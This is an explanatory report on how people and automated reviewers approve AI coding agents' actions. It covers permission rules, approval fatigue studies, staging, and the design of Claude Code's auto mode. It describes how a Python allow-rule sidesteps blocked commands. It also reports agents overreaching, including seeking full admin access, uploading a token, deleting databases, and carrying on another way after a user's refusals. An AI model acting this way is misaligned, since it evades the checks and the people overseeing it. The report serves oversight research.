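When an agent lacks a permission, it interrupts someone to ask for it, and the quickest way to avoid the next interruption is to set a rule that always allows the action. Wang and colleagues note that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's permissions, and that none of the 21 products they examined had a principled way to narrow them again.

Many people use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from a command line, where they type instructions to the computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands, which can control almost anything on a machine. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks turned off entirely.

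Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python in a way that was "essentially equivalent in practice". It doesn't say whether these percentages are of all users or only of those who had written a rule. So about half of the people with an allow-rule, and possibly nearly all, had in effect let the agent run any code.

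The figures cover programmers using one product, and Anthropic published them to explain why it was replacing most approval prompts with an automated check. But these programmers understand computers better than most office workers, and many still removed the limits. A housing officer who has to keep approving the same harmless step has much the same reason to click "always allow".

#### Why permission to run Python is permission to do almost anything

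A rule that allows Python names only one program, but it permits a wide range of actions because Python carries out whatever instructions a file contains, and the agent can write the file. Suppose the housing office permits Python and blocks the commands for deleting files and sending email. The agent can write a short script that deletes a folder or connects to the mail server, and then run it with Python. The permission check allows this because it compares only the command with its list, and Python is on the list.

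The gap matters to the office because its agent fills in letters with a script runner. If scripts can reach the mail server and a working password, the agent can send the letters even though it has no sending tool. A sandbox with no network connection and no stored passwords prevents this, because it limits what a script can reach, whatever the script contains. Adding to the list of blocked commands doesn't, because a script can send the letters without using any of them.

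Anthropic's automated mode ignores users' rules that allow Python and similar languages, unrestricted shell access, or tools that run a project's own scripts. It keeps narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter. Anthropic concedes that any list of dangerous rules will be incomplete.

An agent that manages other people's access can also widen permissions. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control of the account, but an automated check stopped it. The office can avoid this risk more simply by never letting an agent grant permissions or change its own.

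### Permitted acts can still be mistakes

Permissions determine what an agent can do, but whether an act is right often depends on facts that no rule covers. Anthropic's log of misbehaviour includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal group of computers, and another that tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes both to eagerness to finish the job. Tighter permissions might have stopped these two agents, but some engineers need to alter live databases, and an agent working for them would need the same access.

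Good rules can also allow mistakes. In 8 of 288 attacks on Yu and colleagues' banking agent, the attacker's instruction led the agent to pay someone the user had paid before. The attacker got nothing, but the policy allowed a payment the user hadn't asked for.

Suppose the housing office lets its agent send letters after all, under strict rules. The agent has its own account and a credential that expires at the end of the day. It can send one standard letter to each tenant whose account is more than four weeks behind, and only to the address on file. All 40 letters would pass these checks, including the two that nobody should send. The office could add a rule that excludes tenants with repayment plans, if staff recorded every plan in the account. It still couldn't exclude the tenant whose recorded balance is wrong.

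If the office allows the agent only to draft letters, the officer has to send each one herself, and no lost instruction or misleading email can change that. But she can still send them without opening the accounts, and the letters themselves contain no sign of either mistake.

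## How well people review an agent's actions

If the housing office used an approval prompt, its agent could send letters, and the officer would still approve or reject each one. But the office's records would look the same whether she opened the tenant's account before each approval or clicked "approve" because the last 20 letters were fine.

Most research on how people review an agent's actions covers programmers, because coding agents commonly ask for approval before they run a command or change a file. It shows that people often approve actions they should have stopped. The reasons are harder to establish, and the right remedy depends on them. For instance, reducing the number of prompts won't help a reviewer who can't understand them.

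### One dangerous command in each session

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, whom it hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

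The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a separate AI model that can block an agent's actions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers rejected only six commands that the reviewer allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands and let 110 through.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many prompts. But testers who approve everything instantly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner than those who read each one, so part of the drop may be because the late commands went mostly to people who had never been reading the prompts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it accounted for this.

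Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code and was making the automated reviewer the default. Its announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers or the automated reviewer rejected in the experiment, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. (Anthropic has measured false alarms by its automated reviewer separately.)

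The test environment is a bigger problem for the human score. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and some may have assumed, correctly, that a study wouldn't let them destroy anything. Programmers might check a command more carefully if it could delete a month of their own work. But people often take more care than usual when they know someone is evaluating them, so the score could be biased in either direction.

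Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. An action counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. But users had chosen which kind of approval to use, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

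The programmer Simon Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims, but he accepts that repeatedly asking people to approve actions doesn't keep them safe. He also points out that the automated reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Programmers working on their own projects may well catch more than the 13.6% that the testers caught, but even at four times that rate they would miss nearly half.

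None of this shows that careful people review badly. In March, Anthropic wrote that someone who already checks every action carefully would arguably be worse off with its automated reviewer, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Why a 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness

Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of approval prompts. Its August announcement put the figure at 97%. Neither document explains the difference. Users may have become less careful, but the mix of users or prompts may also have changed.

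Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users click through by reflex. They may, but the rate alone can't show it, because most requests are harmless. The same problem arose with the officer who approved 39 of 40 recommendations. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous. One reviewer reads them all and rejects those 10, along with 20 that are safe but unhelpful. Another reads nothing and rejects 30 at random. Both approve 97%, but the second stops, on average, fewer than one of the dangerous actions. The experiment is better evidence than the usage data because the researchers knew which command the testers should have rejected.

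Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for individual actions. This shows that they don't simply accept whatever appears on the screen. The difference is weaker evidence that they neglect individual actions, because people can reject a plan for many reasons besides danger, such as preferring another method or noticing that they explained the task badly. Once they have accepted a plan, most of the commands that follow from it should be acceptable too.

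The approval rate also leaves out actions that never produced a prompt. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some point either run Claude Code with its permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. When someone does this because they are tired of approving everything, the rate doesn't count the actions they stopped reviewing.

### Prompts that users switched off or couldn't understand

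The 290 public reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include many cases like this. Of these reports, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and a national database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed the agent's work.

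Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts. In 31, the user got a prompt with too little information to make a decision. Six reports involved both problems.

An approval prompt can be accurate and still nearly useless. For example, a user asked OpenAI's coding agent to replace one word in a file. The agent asked for permission to run a dense script that checked whether the file existed, replaced the word, and searched the file for both the old and new words. It also offered to stop asking about the editing command in future. The user only needed to know that one word in one file would change, but the agent didn't put it that way.

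Short commands can be harder to review. A request to run a Python file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the file would do.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that excessive and uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything. Their reports show that people switched prompts off, but less clearly why. One user disabled protection against deletions so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The protection was blocking work the user wanted done, so they may not have been tired of prompts.

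Successful reviews rarely lead to a public report, so the collection can't show how often human review works. It does suggest that users shouldn't take all the blame, since weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218 reports, about twice as many as problems with user review did.

### What programmers say about their own reviewing

Salerno and colleagues also asked software practitioners, in interviews and a survey, how they handle approval prompts. They held the interviews between June and August 2026, then used the survey to see whether a wider group recognised the same habits. The 107 survey respondents who had noticed permission requests, or weren't sure whether they had, answered the questions about them.

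Of the respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved them by default. Many said they adjusted their attention to the risk, with 76.6% looking harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% at unexpected requests. This is sensible if the prompt shows which requests are risky. A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after the requests kept looking alike.

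These are volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, and people can't report what they failed to notice, so the true level of scrutiny is probably lower than they reported.

Developers who carefully check an agent's code don't always check its actions as carefully. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers, having discarded nearly two-thirds of the submissions, mostly because people had answered suspiciously fast. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference small enough to be chance. Reading the code again later may not reveal the harm from a careless approval, because a command can delete a file or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code.

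Developers who knew about the dangers weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. A gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, two factors that might affect both how many problems they hear about and how many actions they approve. Developers of systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types of action.

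The survey was exploratory and doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. But it gives an office little reason to expect that a training course on the risks of agents will fix its approvals.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept what an automated system produces instead of checking it themselves, and researchers documented it long before AI agents. Studies of phones and web browsers that Salerno and colleagues review found that users paid limited attention to permission requests, often didn't understand them, and noticed security warnings less as the warnings became familiar. Other studies found that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight these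 policies require, and that the policies can therefore lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms.

Even experts with time to think may follow an agent's lead. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial with 50 professional analysts. Each spent about an hour working with a coding agent to estimate the benefits of an advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it. The work involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it.

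The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices, and more than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so the analysts hadn't made mistakes, and the trial doesn't measure how well people catch errors. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) also notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Still, much of a housing officer's work is discretionary. She may have good grounds either to refer a tenant to the legal team or to offer another month to pay. If the agent argues for referral, she could weigh its reasons, agree, and believe the decision was hers, even though she would have chosen the extra month if the agent had argued for that.

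### Why reviewers approve what they should stop

Approval fatigue is the most familiar explanation for poor review. Reviewers might also lack information, or lack the time or standing to refuse, and these three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Possible cause | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Too many prompts | People review well at first and then get worse. Fewer prompts lead to better decisions. |
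| Too little information | People miss dangerous actions from the start, even when they read the prompt. Clearer prompts help. |
| No time or standing to refuse | People approve more under deadlines, or when a refusal would get them into trouble. They may approve actions they doubt. |

#### Too many prompts

The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this explanation, as do practitioners' admissions that they have become less careful. But fatigue within a session explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept up their early rate throughout, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143 and still missed more than 870. Some testers may have already formed habits from thousands of prompts in their ordinary work, in which case the experiment would understate the effect of repetition.

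Reducing the number of prompts didn't help people block more unwanted actions in one experiment, reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. People who were asked about all 18 actions blocked 59.6% of the unwanted ones. In another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and asked about the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. That group blocked 53.9% of them. Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so this is a weak test of fatigue, but it shows that people can approve unwanted actions without being worn out.

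#### Too little information

Yan's prompts stated the recipient, the amount or the data involved in plain language, and people caught a much larger share of the unwanted actions than Anthropic's testers caught of the dangerous commands. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to compare directly, but the result fits this explanation. In the developer survey, people who looked at a line-by-line display of changes were also less likely to let through four of the riskier types of action, including destructive commands and access to passwords.

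Automated reviewers are a useful comparison because they don't get tired. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested one with and without a report of each command's effects. When the reviewer saw the report as well as the command's text, it blocked 84.3% of dangerous commands and only 1% of matching safe ones. When it saw only the text, it blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. If an untiring reviewer can't tell safe commands from dangerous ones by their text, a programmer in the middle of another task probably can't either.

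Giving reviewers better information also has limits. Anthropic describes its planted commands as clearly dangerous, yet most testers approved them even early in a session. Most likely, many weren't reading the prompts, perhaps because they had learned that prompts are nearly always safe. In Yan's study, people who could read exactly what the agent would do still approved about 40% of the actions nobody had asked for. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. Among people who reviewed each action individually, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

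Reviewers may not realise how much they are missing. Yan also tested a design in which people set their own rules in advance. This blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than approving each action did, but people reported feeling just as much in control. So an office can't find out whether its approvals work by asking the staff who give them.

#### No time or standing to refuse

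Practitioners say they lack the time to review carefully. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, describing a task due in three hours, said "I'm not going to read anything". Another often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to deliver. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) estimate that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. In the developer survey, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep up with the code agents write.

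This makes a shortage of time a very plausible cause, but none of these studies gave similar reviewers different deadlines and compared how many mistakes they caught. So it isn't clear how many more mistakes reviewers would catch with another hour.

The studies don't test how having the authority to refuse affects review. Most participants were supervising an agent that worked for them, and they could reject an action without contradicting a manager, so lack of authority can't explain most of their failures. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees, though, found that refusing had less effect than expected. After several refusals, the agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting those refusals.

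A junior housing officer could be in a weaker position. Her manager may expect all 40 letters to go out by noon, and the office may ask her to justify each letter she holds back but none that she approves. She would then have a reason to approve a letter she doubted, even if the prompt was clear and was the first she had seen that day.

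## Approving plans, consequences and reversible steps

If reviewers approve actions they should stop, an office can change what they approve, what they see, when the software asks them, and how long each approval lasts. Human approval could mean that our housing officer approves each emailed letter separately, or that she approves a plan at nine in the morning and hears nothing more until all the letters have gone.

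### What current products ask people to approve

In a May 2026 survey based largely on public documentation, Wang and colleagues found that 15 of 21 agent products ask for a person's approval while the agent is running. The table groups their findings by the four choices.

| Choice | Common practice | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command or tool call | A batch of actions, a plan, a set of file changes, or wider access |
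| What they see | The raw command, or just a request to allow the action | An explanation of the risk, a line-by-line comparison, or a summary of the plan |
| When the software asks | Varies by product | Before every action, when a command would leave a sandbox, when an action looks risky, or when the agent is unsure |
| How long the answer lasts | Once, with an option to allow the same thing for the session or permanently | Once only |

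Most approval prompts are for a single command and show little else. People get more information in the less common cases: a line-by-line comparison when an agent edits a file, and a summary when it proposes a plan. The survey covers which features exist, not how well reviewers catch mistakes with them.

### Approving a plan

With plan approval, an agent lists the steps it plans to take, and a person accepts or changes them before it starts. Devin, a coding agent, prompts people to approve its plan and later to review the finished code. ACE, a research system, replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision about an abstract plan.

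For the rent arrears, the agent might propose to list the accounts more than four weeks behind, search the mailbox for repayment plans, write to the remaining tenants, and change their records to "warning issued". An officer who sees these steps together may remember that changing the records starts a countdown. She could easily miss this in a prompt about a single record. She can also redirect the agent before it has done any work. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual actions.

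But a plan can't include what the agent hasn't found yet. The officer could approve the mailbox search without knowing that it will return only 100 of 212 messages. The plan wouldn't mention the payment credited to a neighbour's account.

#### When the agent departs from the plan

If the mailbox search fails, the agent could try again, ask the officer, or skip the search and write to everyone. If the approved plan is only text in the conversation, nothing outside the model prevents the agent from skipping the search. The approval is binding only if separate software compares each tool call with the plan and controls what happens when they differ.

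Agents change course as they learn more, so stopping them at every departure from the plan would cause many interruptions, as Shavit's strict plan showed. A more practical rule, similar to Progent's, would let the agent do less than the plan allows but require fresh approval before it adds a recipient, a type of data or an effect.

Even that rule has a gap, because skipping the mailbox search means doing less but makes the letters more likely to be wrong. The plan therefore has to make some steps depend on others, so that no letter can go out until the search has finished.

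The office also needs to know what a refusal covers. An officer who removes "send the letters" from a plan probably wants no letters sent, even by a script. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems let users specify whether they are refusing one action or ruling out a whole approach, and that limits stay in force when an agent changes its plan.

### Choosing when to ask

Some products reduce interruptions by asking for approval only when an action crosses certain boundaries. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that letting commands run freely inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. They also describe RTBAS, a research system that asks only about actions it classifies as risky. In its tests, RTBAS stopped every targeted attack and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%, but none of the 21 products had adopted it.

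*When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) examines how often people should check an agent's work during a long task. The researchers first watched eight people use existing agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end, when an early mistake could have spoiled everything after it. Checking every step was no better, and one participant would rather have done the task alone. When people noticed an error, they typically searched the history to locate it, corrected it, and had the agent redo the work that followed.

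Zhou and colleagues used this pattern to decide where to place checks. Each check takes time, but a longer gap between checks means more work to redo if something goes wrong, so they used a model to find the spacing with the lowest expected total time. In a test with 48 people, this approach was about 14% faster than a single check at the end, and 39 of them preferred it.

The model minimises time, which is sensible when the agent can redo its work, as with a spreadsheet, but less so when a tenant has already read a letter. The housing agent could search accounts, select tenants and write all 40 letters without interruption, because none of this affects a tenant. The officer most needs to check the work just before the first email goes out, even if minimising time would put the check elsewhere.

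### Showing what an action would complete

Even a well-timed check fails if the screen leaves out information the reviewer needs. Hossain and colleagues describe an invoice file that looked harmless unless the reviewer knew it contained rows the user hadn't allowed the agent to send.

To find out what reviewers need to see, the researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. Everyone made 12 decisions, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. The simplest screen gave a short description of the action. Another added the exact details of the tool call, and a third also included the user's original instruction and a chronological log of earlier events.

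The fourth screen contained the same facts as the third but organised them around the consequence. In the invoice case, it quoted the user's restriction. Directly above the approval buttons, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor if sent. It didn't label this a violation. Reviewers could open the underlying events to check the description.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
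|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Tool call, original instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of reorganising it is less certain. After adjusting for differences such as the type of task, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the consequence screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the plausible range ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. An office therefore has stronger reasons to show reviewers the original instruction and the relevant history than to choose a particular layout.

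Reviewers with the consequence screen still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, they and the reviewers with the log each approved 7 of 30 requests. On average, half the requests the volunteers reviewed contained a violation. An officer who sees one bad letter a month would probably be less alert.

#### Where the consequence statement comes from

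The agent can't be trusted to describe the consequences of its actions, since it may have misunderstood the task or followed an attacker's instructions. The researchers therefore used separate software that records the agent's tool calls and tracks which sources the agent used to make each file. In a test without human reviewers, this software recognised 107 of 120 violations. It missed seven and reported that it lacked the evidence to judge the other six.

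The same software can block actions without asking anyone. In 120 runs that included an attack, blocking cut the number in which one agent carried out unauthorised actions from 52 to 6. The number of legitimate tasks the agent completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120 (83.3%). But when the researchers removed part of the activity record and had the software block anything it couldn't judge, the completion rate fell to 76.7%. They suggest sending these uncertain cases to a person and stating what evidence is missing.

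That would help our housing officer. Her screen could show that approval would send 40 warnings and start 40 countdowns, and that the mailbox search had left out 112 messages. She would then have a reason to stop and look for repayment plans. She would still not learn of the misdirected payment, because the software would rely on the same incorrect account balance as the agent.

A confident but incorrect consequence statement could also make a reviewer less careful than they would be with no statement at all. Hossain and colleagues recognise this risk but didn't test whether people notice when a statement is wrong.

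### Letting the reviewer correct the action

Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, offers two kinds of human review. With "user confirmation", a person accepts or rejects the proposed action. With "return of control", they can also change its details or add information before it goes ahead. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person respond to the same request by approving, editing or rejecting it.

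Editing is most useful when an action is mostly right. Suppose the officer notices the repayment plan while reviewing a batch of 40 letters. If she can only accept or reject the whole batch, she has to either hold up the other 39 letters or send a bad one, and she may send it to meet a noon deadline. If she can edit the batch, she can remove that letter and send the rest.

The correction has to reach the agent's later steps too, or the agent may still change that tenant's record and start the countdown.

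### Why approval should cover exact content and expire

An approval means little if the content can change afterwards. Suppose the officer approves a letter asking for £640, and the agent accidentally changes the amount to £6,400 while fixing the layout. To catch such changes, the office's software can calculate a short code from the exact recipient, text and attachments when she approves the letter, and calculate it again just before sending. If the codes differ, the letter needs a new approval.

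Even an unchanged command can do more than its reviewer expected. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) describes a developer who approves a command to save certain changes to a project. A script in the project runs whenever someone saves changes and adds other edited files to the save. The command matches the approval exactly and nobody has attacked the system, but the result still includes work the developer didn't mean to save. Wang proposes tying each approval to a particular person, agent, session, tool, set of details, scope and expiry time, but finds that this can't reliably catch such side effects.

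The housing office's countdown is one such side effect. An officer who approves the exact change to a tenant's record also starts the countdown, whether or not she knows it, so she needs to see the effect of the change as well as its content.

Approvals should expire because the facts behind them change. If the officer approves a letter on Friday and the tenant pays on Saturday, nobody should send it on Monday. For rent letters, a change in the balance should cancel the approval even if its time limit has not passed.

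Many products instead encourage people to make approvals permanent. Some systems also try to learn users' preferences from their past decisions, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. Someone who clicked "allow" 20 times in a rush may not want the software to make the same choice next month.

People also seem reluctant to decide cases in advance. In Yan's experiment, one group set a lasting rule for each of four consequences: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This makes sense, because a single rule for "sending or publishing" has to cover both a flight confirmation and a public post about someone's travel plans.

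Asking people at the time didn't protect them well, however. The agent carried out 148 unwanted actions in this group. People had approved 133 of them when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Making approvals expire sooner prevents an office from acting on outdated decisions, but it doesn't make people more careful when they decide again.

### How staging turns an act back into a draft

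Staging holds an agent's change in a provisional state until someone releases it. Programmers already do this with pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before anyone adds them to the main version. An unsent email works similarly. The agent can finish its work, but the work has no effect if everyone ignores it. Staging therefore restores the condition that made the draft-versus-decide rule work for chatbots.

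Several related techniques also make mistakes easier to stop or repair, but they don't all wait for a person.

| Technique | How it works | What happens if nobody looks |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request or unsent draft | The change waits for a person to release it | Nothing |
| Held outbox | A message waits for a fixed time, and a person can cancel it | The message goes out |
| Soft deletion | The software hides an item and keeps it for a fixed time | The item disappears permanently |
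| Snapshot | The software saves an earlier state that someone can restore | The change stays in place |
| Compensating action | Someone takes a new action to offset the old one, such as issuing a refund | The harm remains |

A held outbox resembles a draft, but its letters go out unless someone stops them. If the housing office holds letters for an hour and the officer is at lunch, all 40 will go out without her seeing them. An office that wants a person to decide has to keep the letters unsent until that person releases them.

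Snapshots and compensating actions can cause problems. If the office restores its tenant records to their state at nine o'clock, it may lose payments that staff entered at ten. If it cancels a countdown and sends an apology, the tenant has still received a threatening letter.

#### A file system that waits for the user

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that stages every change an agent makes to files. The agent works as if its changes were real, but the original files stay the same. At the end, the user reviews the changes and accepts or discards them, and the agent can't accept them itself. YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files changed, so the agent can reverse its own mistakes.

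The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user before proceeding in the other. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, including the deletion of the project's source folder in one task. The original files were safe because no user had accepted the changes.

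Each project had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a program stood in for the user. So the test shows that staging can keep damage reversible, but not that a busy person would notice a missing folder in a long list of changes.

The design of the release step matters for the same reason. If an agent prepares 40 letters to go out with a single "send all" button, the officer still has the final say, but she has fewer occasions to think about each tenant than when she pasted in the letters herself.

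### Acts that are hard to stage or undo

Disclosure is the clearest case of a step that can be impossible to reverse. An office can change a leaked password, but it can't make someone forget a tenant's diagnosis. Staging can hold an outgoing message but can't undo the agent's reading of a private file, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads a file in a sensitive location, and blocks the access if nobody answers in time.

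Staging works well for messages until someone sends them. After that, a correction may clear up a misunderstanding, but it can't undo the worry the first letter caused. Similarly, the office can hold a payment before sending it, but a refund may depend on whether the recipient cooperates and still has the money.

Staging also works poorly when the next step depends on a reply. An agent arranging an office move can't find out whether a moving company is free on Tuesday until its email is sent. It has to wait for someone to release each message or base the rest of the plan on a guess. For this kind of work, an office could let the agent send simple questions to a short list of approved recipients and stage any message that accepts a price or reveals personal information.

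### Delay, attention and careless approval

Waiting for approval can do harm. If an agent stages a notice about a gas leak while the officer is on leave, the tenants need someone else to release it. An office that uses staging has to name a deputy and decide which messages can't wait.

Better information also takes longer to read. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took about twice as long with the consequence screen as with a short description. At those speeds, reviewing 40 letters would take about 22 minutes instead of 11. Participants also rated the work as considerably more demanding.

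Staging can reduce interruptions, but it moves some of the user's work to the end. In tests on 112 routine file tasks, the agent had to wait for the user an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, and nearly all the tasks were completed in both cases. These counts exclude the final review, which might take longer than answering the prompts it replaced.

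A more serious objection is that people will approve carelessly if they think they can undo anything. Salerno and colleagues found some evidence for this. In their survey, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, and some interviewees paid less attention to requests there. But a practice environment may not contain the damage. PocketOS's agent, for example, deleted the live database.

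Reviewers may still be right to pay less attention to reversible actions. They already miss a great deal when software asks them about everything, and they could spend the time they save on a file anyone can restore checking an eviction claim instead. None of these studies compared the same reviewers with and without an undo option, so they don't show how much carelessness the option causes or whether reviewers use the saved time well.

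Relying on undo works only if reviewers know which actions they can reverse. Salerno and colleagues recommend that approval prompts show whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. That information should come from testing the recovery method, not from the agent, which may be wrong, as Replit's agent was about Lemkin's database.

Somebody also has to notice the mistake while recovery is still possible. Zhong and colleagues found that users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the public reports that recorded when they became aware of it. But people rarely report damage they haven't noticed, so the true share is probably lower. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions would have helped PocketOS, where the loss was obvious at once, but it wouldn't help the housing office if an agent deleted a folder of repayment agreements that nobody needed to open until the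 following month.

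## Automated reviewers in place of human approval

Plan approval, clearer screens and staging still need a person to check an action before it takes effect. An automated reviewer removes that person from most decisions. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, where, according to Anthropic's current documentation, a second model "reviews actions instead of you".

### What auto mode reviews

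Auto mode checks each action in a fixed order. It first applies the user's and the organisation's rules, which can block an action, allow it or force an approval prompt, but it ignores very broad allow-rules. Next, it usually lets Claude read files, and edit those in the project folder, without review. Anthropic reasons that reviewing every edit would slow routine coding, and that programmers can inspect edits later in the project's saved history. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, including most commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

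The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and any standing instructions for the project. It doesn't see the agent's explanations or what the tools returned. Anthropic leaves out the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to allow a blocked action, and it leaves out the tool results because files and web pages may contain hidden instructions. In the company's tests, a reviewer that saw everything was worse at catching overreach than this one. A reviewer that saw only the tool calls missed the least overreach, but it blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

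Under this design, if the agent tries to cancel job 123 and the user never mentioned that number, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up. At the housing office, the reviewer would see the officer's instruction to send letters and the text of each letter. It wouldn't see the payment histories, or that the mailbox search had returned only 100 of 212 messages, so it couldn't identify the two tenants who shouldn't get a letter.

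A separate check scans tool output and warns the agent about text that looks like a prompt injection. When one agent passes work to another, auto mode's reviewer examines the assignment before the subagent starts, then the subagent's actions, and finally its finished work.

### How the reviewer judges consent

Many risky actions are fine if the user asked for them, so the reviewer has to judge consent as well as danger. Anthropic instructs the reviewer to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "Can we fix this?" counts as a question and doesn't authorise a fix.

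To clear a block, the user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. A force-push, for example, overwrites a project's shared history, and according to Anthropic, telling Claude "you can force-push" isn't enough to clear the block because it doesn't specify the branch. An approval normally covers one action. Some blocks stay in place whatever the user types, including those on sending secrets outside the organisation. To send them anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

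Users can also set limits in conversation. If the officer types "wait until I review before sending", the reviewer should block every letter until she lifts the restriction, even if Claude concludes that she has finished reviewing. But the reviewer has to find her message in the conversation at each check, and Anthropic warns that compaction can remove it. Yue blamed the same process for her deleted emails. Anthropic recommends a blocking rule in the settings for limits that must be guaranteed.

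When the reviewer blocks an action, Claude receives a reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets approval prompts again. In March, repeated blocks ended the run if the agent was part of an automatic process with nobody there to answer. In the current version, the blocked action doesn't happen but Claude keeps working.

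### What Anthropic measured in March 2026

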